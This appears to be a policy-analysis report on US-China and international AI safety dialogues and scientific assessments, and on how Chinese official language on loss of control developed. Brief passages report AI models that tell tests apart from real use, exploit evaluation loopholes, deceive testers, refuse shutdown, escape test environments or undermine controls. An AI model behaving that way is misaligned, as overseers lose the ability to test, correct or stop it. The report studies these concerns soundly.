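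*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse 2024), a Concordia report, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which focused on the safety of frontier AI. By comparison, China and the United States alone had at least 40 dialogues on all subjects. The participants were mostly foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists.

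### What an intermediary does

An intermediary first has to choose participants who know the subject, can speak fairly freely, and have someone in government who will listen to them afterwards. The choice affects the result, since worried scientists will probably agree on a warning, while a group of weapons specialists will probably talk about weapons. Brookings and Tsinghua have brought back much the same teams each time, so the participants don't have to start again at every meeting. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion of the dialogue, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian said that more than 20 Chinese experts contribute to it and also meet among themselves. The dialogue has therefore also given Chinese specialists a reason to talk to one another.

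Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a document on AI *anquan* may be about systems that escape human control, hackers who steal a model, or both. Concordia translates it as "safety/security" when the meaning is unclear. A translator who always chose "safety" would make Chinese officials seem much more worried about catastrophe than they are.

Intermediary organisations also brief each side on the other. An American official who thinks that nobody in China worries about loss of control has little reason to propose talks about it. In *Op-Ed: China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously*, first published in *Time*, Tse attacked this belief as an excuse for reckless American haste.

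If participants want to publish something, the intermediary has to find wording they can accept. The organisers of IDAIS ask people to sign a consensus statement. Concordia AI asked for much less after a closed workshop it held with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore in December 2024, attended by more than 20 specialists from over six countries. In its summary, Concordia AI (2024) attributed no remarks to individuals and warned that participants did not necessarily endorse everything in it. Such rules make it easier for people with cautious employers to take part, but the summary can't show what any one participant believes.

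Taking a dialogue's results to officials matters most for influence, but it leaves the fewest public records. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings dialogue who has also worked in government, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about what such talks produce. They can adopt an idea or reject it. This makes influence hard to trace, because an official who adopts an idea need not say where it came from.

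### Concordia AI

Brian Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety and founded Concordia. According to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, he had also advised the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. He remained a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford, while running Concordia.

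Concordia is a certified social enterprise, a business with a public purpose, and describes itself as the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. Zhou and colleagues say that it is not affiliated with any government or political group and takes no money from them. They disclose consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore as a potential conflict of interest, but say that this work was unrelated to their report. They don't name the companies or give the amounts, so outsiders can't judge how much Concordia depends on any one client.

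Many Western readers know Concordia AI through its newsletter, which had more than 700 subscribers by May 2024, including staff of AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and news organisations. When the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, Concordia summarised what Chinese experts were writing about AI, and cautioned that their views were not official policy but helped shape the debate in China. The newsletter's archive, *AI Safety in China*, also has two issues from September 2026 on new Chinese safety policy and the next round of talks with the United States.

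Tse handed out Concordia's first report on the state of AI safety in China at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. The second report found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from about six a month in the seven months before that. The research groups included Microsoft's laboratory in Asia, so the figure does not measure interest among Chinese institutions alone.

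The second report also included findings unfavourable to China, which suggests that the organisation was not only trying to reassure Western readers. Zhou and colleagues found that top national leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety, without any apparent focus on frontier risks. They also wrote that three leading Chinese developers seemed to have done little about such risks.

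Within China, Concordia has tried to build up the field of AI safety as well as describe it. It ran what it calls the country's first fellowship on AI safety and alignment, and in June 2023 it co-hosted a day of talks on the subject at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. It is also deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, which four central government departments oversee. The committee's safety benchmark deals mostly with content and data security, but it also tests whether a model appeals for rights or shows "anti-humanity tendencies". Concordia's seat gave it access to the people who wrote those tests, but is not evidence that Concordia proposed them.

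China Focus reports that Concordia AI hosted the safety and governance forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025, and was the conference's official governance adviser in 2025. Premier Li Qiang attended the conference both times, and Concordia notes that no official of his rank had done so before, though he may not have heard what the experts said at the forum. In July 2026 Concordia used the conference to launch a new version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and the following month it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia has a conflict of interest if the platform rates models developed by its paying clients.

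Concordia claims only modest influence. In 2024 it listed briefings, appointments, press coverage and readers, and did not claim to have changed any regulation. These are all forms of access, at the low end of a scale that runs up to policies that require sacrifices. But the lack of larger claims is weak evidence that Concordia had no further effect, because an organisation in Beijing could annoy the officials it works with by taking credit for their decisions.

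### The Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, has close ties to FAR.AI, the research organisation that publicised the Venice meeting. The forum describes itself on FAR.AI's website as a tax-exempt American non-profit, or 501(c)(3). It also researches AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops. In March 2026 its researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus.

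Its stated mission is to promote global coordination that minimises extreme risks from AI. That is a reasonable basis for helping scientists write a joint proposal, but it gives a sceptical official some reason to treat an IDAIS statement as the work of an advocacy group with distinguished members.

The forum does not name its donors in that description. The Berggruen Institute helped pay for the Brookings dialogue and co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, so the two series share at least one backer.

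### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue began four years before IDAIS and grew out of a fear of war. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that by about 2018 people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race. He and his colleagues worried that each country would build up its military AI because the other was doing so, and that a misunderstanding could then start a conflict neither wanted. They began with two countries because they thought norms on nuclear weapons had also started between the superpowers and then spread.

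According to Xiao, Brookings proposed the talks to a former Chinese vice foreign minister, apparently Fu Ying, after a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019. The first round took place that October. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, put the total at 14 rounds. The teams usually met in third countries, but met online during the pandemic.

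The two sides published nothing about the talks for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other on subjects such as how AI can fail. Meserole considered these memos among the most useful things they did. A country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers expects the rival to rush, and so has a reason to cut corners itself. A memo from the rival's experts describing the same dangers weakens that reason.

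The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, and designed them so that nobody could tell whether China or the United States was responsible. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers each side took most seriously.

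The dialogue's most concrete products are Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and its Chinese counterparts. Each team writes its own definitions instead of agreeing on common ones, so that readers can see where the two differ. The American experts stress that none of their definitions is official, though many come from Defense Department documents.

The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, including because it is misaligned or capable of deception, self-improvement and self-replication. This could include a failure that lasts an hour. They define existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Harm to a fifth of the population, about 1.6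 billion people, would fall far short of extinction, which is what many AI scientists mean by the phrase. Two experts could therefore sign the same warning about existential risk and have quite different events in mind.

The subjects of the glossary have changed over time. The first six terms, which the teams discussed in February 2024, concerned weapons, unmanned systems, autonomy and how people work with machines, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. A year later the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that they discussed the meaning of loss of control in Dubai that November. It was again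 a main subject when over 40 people met in Munich for the 14th round in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

This shift is some evidence that catastrophe concern has reached experts outside the IDAIS circle, because the organisers had built the teams around national security and had not just gathered people who already agreed with Yoshua Bengio. But it doesn't show who introduced the subject, since by 2025 anyone who followed AI policy had heard of loss of control. In January of that year, Ryan Hass of Brookings said that the Chinese participants seemed more sceptical than the Americans about when, or even whether, artificial general intelligence would arrive. They may have wanted to define the danger without expecting it soon.

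One documented link to the scientists is Xiao's 2026 essay, which cites the International AI Safety Report led by Bengio. But she cites the report on the dangers of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentions loss of control only as a topic of Track 2 talks.

The glossary has had no obvious effect on official language in the United States. China Focus considers it more precise than the US government's terminology, but notes that no mechanism feeds the glossary's definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency.

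### Shared careers and a few donors

Many people in these organisations have worked in the same places. According to China Focus, several spent time at GovAI. Besides Tse, they include Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum; Allan Dafoe, who went to Google DeepMind; and Jade Leung, who went to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Jason Zhou, the first-named author of Concordia's 2024 report, studied at Tsinghua and worked in Beijing for the US-China Business Council, according to DigiChina's *Jason Zhou*.

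The Brookings dialogue also has links to government and to other organisations. Meserole left to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Concordia has briefed. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Xiao is also vice dean of a Tsinghua institute whose dean, Xue Lan, has signed three IDAIS statements.

Shared careers make introductions easier and help people trust a colleague's account of a country they don't know, but they also leave fewer independent sources. For example, Concordia and the Carnegie Endowment are both common sources on how Chinese views of AI safety have changed, and they have written reports together, so their agreement should not count as two separate confirmations.

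The Western organisations also depend on a few private funders. China Focus lists the main funders of this kind of cooperation as the Berggruen Institute, the Minderoo Foundation and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. Private money has kept the Brookings dialogue going through two changes of American president. By contrast, US–China climate cooperation relied on support from national leaders and shrank when Donald Trump withdrew his in his first term.

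China Focus argues that the personal ties would keep cooperation alive even if one channel closed. That seems right if a government closes it, but less so if a donor loses interest, because several channels might then close together. Kahl said the Brookings dialogue "would not be possible" without Minderoo. Minderoo's founder, the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, traced the project to a conversation he had with "a very senior leader". He used his welcoming remarks at the 2025 event to promote his own slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens". But the two rounds after that year's Munich meeting dealt mainly with other subjects, so he does not seem to have set the agenda.

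### The intermediary's dilemma

An intermediary can lose trust in Washington or London for the same reasons it is trusted in Beijing. Concordia would have much less to tell Western readers without its place on Chinese committees and at Chinese conferences, but those readers may wonder whether an organisation that needs such access can write freely about the people who grant it.

There is some evidence that closeness to the Chinese state reduces credibility in the West. China Focus reports that Western researchers ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or a message from the state, and that the answer affects which joint projects they can undertake. The doubt is greatest about bodies such as the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include agencies with direct government ties. Xiao's essay could strengthen this doubt, because she criticises American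 export controls and asks Washington to change its mindset but asks for no comparable change from Beijing. She may well believe what she writes, but American readers cannot easily tell whether she does.

Concordia's main defence is its record of reporting unwelcome facts. Its choice of subject is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues leave out lethal autonomous weapons to focus on civilian risks. This is a sensible limit for a report on frontier AI, but it also means that Concordia, which is based in Beijing, does not have to write about the Chinese army.

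Chinese officials have their own grounds for suspicion. Concordia's founder held a post at a British research centre, the Safe AI Forum is an American charity, and a former Pentagon official has led the Brookings team, which American and Australian donors have funded. Since 2017 Chinese law has required foreign non-profits to register with the police and find a Chinese sponsor, so the government already treats foreign money in this sector as a security matter. This may be one reason Concordia operates as a fee-earning enterprise in Beijing. Any harm from such suspicion would be hard for outsiders to see, because an official who distrusts an organiser can decline the invitation.

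American organisers also meet distrust at home. Hass said he had heard scepticism about Track 2 talks both in government and since leaving. China Focus urges Washington to regard joint research as "intelligence, not concession", which suggests that some people there see it as a concession.

Brookings and Tsinghua deal with this partly by running a dialogue that requires very little trust. Edelman says it rests on "mutual interest", since the two governments do not trust each other on AI. The teams use separate definitions, so each can keep its own country's language, and they meet in a third country, so neither is the other's guest. Brookings also says it is independent of its donors and attributes all views to the individual speakers.

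Concordia relies more on disclosure, which is harder to get right for both Chinese and Western audiences. Western readers would find Concordia easier to trust if it named its clients and any donors. But if these included foreign foundations, naming them could confirm Chinese officials' suspicions.

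## Scientific assessments that governments commission or host

The scientists in the IDAIS dialogues wrote what they could agree on, and governments had no formal say in the text. When governments commission an assessment, they may pick the chair, nominate experts, comment on drafts and put their names to the result. The scientists gain attention, because an official who has commented on a draft will probably read the final version and can't easily dismiss it as campaigning. But the scientists also have to answer the question the governments asked, deal with comments from states that want different things, and usually avoid telling any of them what to do.

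A sentence about loss of control in a commissioned assessment is weaker evidence of what the most worried scientists believe than the same sentence elsewhere, but better evidence of what many governments' nominees will accept.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit, including China and the United States, agreed in November 2023 to support a scientific report on the most capable AI systems. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work and provided the secretariat. The mandate limited the writers to summarising existing research and ruled out policy recommendations from the start.

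An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Each country at Bletchley could nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel would meet at least twice while the scientists were preparing a report, and would comment on the drafts. Bengio chose the writers. He had to seek consensus among the nominees, but if they could not agree, he decided the wording and offered to record their dissent in a footnote or appendix.

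The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* claims that neither governments nor industry had any influence over its content. The writers considered all feedback and included it where they thought it necessary, so the claim is too strong if it means that comments from governments and industry changed nothing. It is more believable if it means that no government could force a change.

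The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* panel names 28 national nominees, more than half of whom held government posts. Members agree to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This gives the panel a more direct route to governments than IDAIS, whose participants have to find officials willing to listen. It is hard to establish how many members have shared the findings at home, because briefings to their own ministers leave few public traces.

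China's nominee was Zeng Yi, who has signed three IDAIS statements. The Chinese government was willing to be represented by a scientist whose fears about AI were publicly known. That is better evidence of his standing than a conversation at a dialogue would be. But the government may have chosen him because he was already well known abroad, and his nomination does not show that officials shared his fears.

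Other Chinese participants came from the same circle. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the senior advisers to the second edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its writers. Stuart Russell was also an adviser, so all four founders of IDAIS took part. The 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but no company from mainland China. The contributors were still more varied than the IDAIS signatories, and included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI.

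The second edition, by Bengio and his co-writers, concludes, as the first did, that existing AI systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, but finds that they are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reports that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. The edition covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

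A government could use these findings to argue for waiting or for acting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They also acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it comes mostly from theory, modelling and laboratory studies.

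The rules for the first report asked its writers to say where experts agree and, where they don't, to explain why. The second edition's executive summary does this most clearly for jobs. Some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could sharply reduce employment and wages. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. On loss of control, the summary gives a single finding about current systems and does not explain disagreement in the same way. Researchers disagree much more about future systems, which an official who reads only the summary could easily miss.

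Leaving out recommendations lets governments with opposed policies support the same report. It also means that Bengio has to keep his role as chair separate from his role as a researcher. In his interview with Transformer, he argued that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest, but said he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair.

### The American absence in 2026

In July 2025 the American nominee was Abby Warren, a senior lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The second edition's list of nominating countries omits the United States but includes every other country on the July membership list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number of nominating countries as 29, which matches that list. Bengio has reportedly said that the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

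The published list, which is the best evidence, shows that the American government was no longer among the named participants. The word "sign" may suggest a more formal step than there was, since the rules for the first report did not ask governments to sign anything. Although the government withdrew, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the second edition, and the main American AI companies reviewed it.

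The list doesn't show why the government withdrew. It may have disliked the report's contents or been retreating from international bodies in general. Its behaviour at the United Nations that month supports the second explanation. When the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and appealed to national sovereignty. She can't have been objecting to the panel's findings, because it had not yet published anything. An internal American comment on the safety report's final draft would be much better evidence of the motive.

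### The United Nations panel

The United Nations says an expert advisory body proposed the panel in 2024. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments would discuss the panel's work. The Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States demanded a vote on a different text the same day but not on this one, so its objection seems to have hardened over the next six months.

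The Secretary-General selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that governments approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the Russian expert's links to a state-owned bank created a conflict of interest. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

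The UN panel's Chinese members are Song Haitao, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist (Li 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). None of the Chinese scientists most prominent in IDAIS is on the panel, so if Song and Wang endorsed a strong finding on loss of control, it would be more informative than another signature from Yao or Zhang.

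The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven subjects, from the economy to child safety, so catastrophe is a small part of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs decided against policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

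The co-chairs were more alarmed when speaking for themselves. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Ressa wrote of risks to "our species". These remarks are evidence of the co-chairs' views, but the other 38 members did not necessarily agree to them.

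The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first session of the Global Dialogue, which was open to all 193 member states. Governments and others had sent more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments gave these answers before the report came out, so the answers show what states wanted from the dialogue, not how states responded to the science.

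The speeches were mostly in line with existing policies. The European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States took part at working level, although its representative had earlier called both the dialogue and the panel an overreach by the UN, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. China had told the General Assembly in February that capacity-building should be a "core issue" for the panel.

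Later that month Brookings held a discussion of the summer's summits under rules that keep speakers anonymous. Some participants thought the panel's report had broadened the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the talks in Geneva abstract. Governments have authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's members serve until 2029. Unless governments extend the dialogue, the panel will still be writing reports after the forum designed to discuss them has ended.

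### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government hosts assessments more than it commissions them. It brought AI safety researchers together in April 2025 and May 2026, and each meeting led to a report on research priorities. Other governments do not formally nominate the participants or approve the text. Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, share the secretariat with Singapore's digital regulator. This makes the process similar to IDAIS, except that a government sponsors it and the report lists contributors, who take part as individuals, whereas IDAIS has signatories.

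The first edition treated control as an engineering problem. Euronews (2025) reports that the researchers called for monitoring, kill switches and the use of AI that can't act independently to guard AI that can. The second edition puts more emphasis on systems that undermine such controls. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says this behaviour is already a major obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. It adds that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so staff may struggle to check whether the oversight works. The contributors want research on tests that remain reliable when a model detects that it is being tested, and on ways to verify oversight done by AI.

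In 2025 the contributors noted that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but a research agenda doesn't require them to agree. The second edition argues that sharing much of the knowledge from this research would benefit everyone at "little to no competitive cost".

This probably helps explain why the Singapore process attracts people who stayed away from IDAIS. The second edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, which were all absent from the first four IDAIS statements. Zhou Bowen, who attended the Shanghai dialogue but did not sign its statement, sits on the steering committee. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and the state-linked Chinese academy CAICT also had staff among the contributors, but no American government body did.

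Some of the same people worked on both this report and the International AI Safety Report, so one is not independent confirmation of the other. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of this report's three lead writers, also worked on the 2026 safety report, as did Ng, who helped coordinate the writing in Singapore.

### What the assessments have achieved

| Grade of influence | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
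|---|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | Nominees, many of them officials, read drafts | Findings presented to a meeting of all member states | Staff of several government bodies contributed |
| Adopted wording | Second-hand reports concerning China and California | Too early to judge | No clear case |
| New institutions | A series with a British secretariat but no permanent home | A panel with members appointed until 2029 | A second meeting and report, with a government host |
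| Policy that costs the state something | No clear case | No clear case | No clear case |

Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the safety report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law, and that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, draw partly on the same report. The speakers are anonymous and the summary doesn't identify the Chinese provisions, so readers can't check the claim about Chinese law from the summary alone. Even if that claim is correct, a legislature could adopt the malfunction category without fearing catastrophe, because it includes ordinary errors such as invented facts as well as loss of control.

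An assessment's influence is also harder to trace when it makes no recommendations. If a government made screening of DNA orders mandatory, a researcher could look for a connection to the London IDAIS statement, which had recommended such screening. For the safety report, a researcher could only look for matching definitions, categories and findings, many of which were in general use before the report included them.

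### Whether the climate comparison holds

The *Fourth progress report* from Britain's AI Safety Institute describes the safety report as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The main similarity is that experts review existing research for governments and leave policy to them. But Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments play a much larger part in the IPCC. They help define its questions, settle its rules of procedure and approve the summaries for policymakers, though scientists still assess the evidence and draft the reports.

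Government approval gives the IPCC's findings political weight, since a state that has approved a summary can't easily disown it. Neither of the AI reports has this kind of approval. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that this bloc wanted some formal link between governments and the new panel. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution that governments adopted left the panel to write its own procedures.

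The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested, as a compromise to win political support, letting an advisory council change the wording of the panel's annual report by a two-thirds majority for each amendment. A government that wanted to soften a finding on loss of control would have needed two-thirds of the council to agree.

The IPCC's slow pace is a strong argument against copying it more closely. Its assessments take six or seven years, so an AI assessment begun in 2026 on that schedule would appear in 2032 or later. Even an annual AI report needed an interim update in October 2025. But a faster schedule leaves less time for review, and the UN AI panel's thematic briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports.

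Another difference is that companies fund much AI research and control access to the most capable systems. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. Including such people gives a panel more knowledge of unreleased models, but the panel then has to persuade governments that their employers don't influence its findings.

Oweke argues that scientific panels can spur collective action when they balance credibility with political support. The climate record is less encouraging, since the Kyoto Protocol that governments agreed in 1997, after two IPCC assessments, was rather weak.

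## What changed in China and what the scientists had to do with it

Since 2021 Chinese government documents have called for AI to stay under human control, though the early ones did not explain how it might escape. By September 2026 a framework written under the country's internet regulator described models that deceive their testers, refuse to shut down and break out of test environments. Over the same years several Chinese members of IDAIS advised ministries, worked in state institutes and set up China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. The two developments may be connected, but the official language has domestic origins that predate the dialogues, and the government had its own reasons to talk about safety.

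### The official record

The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2021 ethical norms included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats this as the first significant sign in Chinese policy of worries that technical experts had held since the late 2010s. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries must "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and be able to press a stop button at critical moments. MIRI, an American research group that wants an international agreement on AI, quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects only encouraging statements but gives their dates.

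In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Communist Party leaders set economic and social plans for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but didn't specify which AI risks it covered. According to Singer and colleagues, the official explainer referred to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official from Jiangsu Province later wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology". The plenum text is therefore good evidence that the party wanted to regulate AI, but weak evidence that its leaders feared a catastrophe.

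The first explicit scenario came two months later, in the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added that this could follow a sudden leap in AI systems' intelligence, and included a new governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

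Xi Jinping took up the subject in July 2026, in his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked for measures "to forestall loss of control" and said AI must always remain under human control. Version 3.0 of the framework followed on 14 September. Its preface says AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should be alert to whether the speed and direction of its development will exceed their foresight and control.

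| Date | Document or speech | Wording on control | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | An "AI safety supervision and regulation system" | Officials should build such a system; developers have no new duty |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | Nothing directly; it offers technical guidance |
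| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "Technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" | Officials should build these systems |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "Preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | Nothing directly; it prepares technical standards |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour |
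| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI "always under human control" | It sets a direction, with no specific duty |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI's self-improvement may exceed human control | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations |

The frameworks matter mainly because Chinese regulators tend to turn guidance into rules quickly. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first framework, the committee that issued it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. However, the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention are about labelling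 AI-generated content, which has interested the Chinese government for much longer than loss of control has.

The May 2026 guidelines go further by giving developers duties, but only for agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They also require that users keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. According to The Standard's version of the same Reuters report (2026), China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world.

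In these documents, "loss of control" can mean something much less serious than what worried scientists mean by it. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes a system that stops working according to its rules from one that people no longer command. An agent that deletes the wrong files would fit the first description without threatening anyone's life. "Operational loss of control" in the May guidelines probably covers many such cases, while the power-seeking scenario in the first framework clearly concerns a larger danger.

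Officials also admit that they cannot yet check everything they ask for. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails still had to be developed. The newest framework asks companies to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, but without such tests a regulator would struggle to tell whether they had done so.

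### Routes from the scientists to the state

The clearest link between the scientists and Chinese policy is Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who has signed three IDAIS statements. He chaired the advisory body that published the ethical norms of 2021, and Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. A phrase about human control from those norms reappeared almost word for word in Xi's speech five years later. The phrase is general enough for Xi's speechwriters to have thought of it independently. But Chinese experts had put the idea into a ministry document two years before IDAIS existed, so the dialogues cannot be the origin of China's official interest in human control. They could still have made the idea more urgent or more specific.

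Ideas may also have travelled from China to the dialogues. By early July 2024, several Chinese institutions had published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that called AI safety a global public good. The scientists at the Venice dialogue used the same expression in September. A researcher who looked only for IDAIS phrases in Chinese documents could mistake an earlier Chinese use of a phrase for a borrowing from IDAIS.

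In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, held its second study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, an AI professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the members. The official readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. Xi repeated this list in a July 2026 speech, adding laws and regulations at the start. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) then gives Xi's longer list in the same order and, like his speech, follows it with the demand that AI always remain under human control.

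The drafters of version 3.0 therefore seem to have taken that principle from the leadership. Tracing what scientists contributed means looking at how the leaders' own text came about, starting with Zheng's briefing. The readout gives the leaders' conclusions but doesn't show which of them came from him. Singer and colleagues say only that the group behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the Western institutes, "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking.

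A third route goes through state institutes that employ signatories. Two staff members of CAICT signed the Shanghai statement of 25 July 2025. The next day CAICT's president presented a set of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, together with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state institute. Wang Miao (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reports that the new set added the prevention of frontier AI risks and international cooperation to commitments from December 2024. One day leaves little time for drafting, so the Shanghai statement is unlikely to have caused the addition. More likely, people in the same institutions were working on both.

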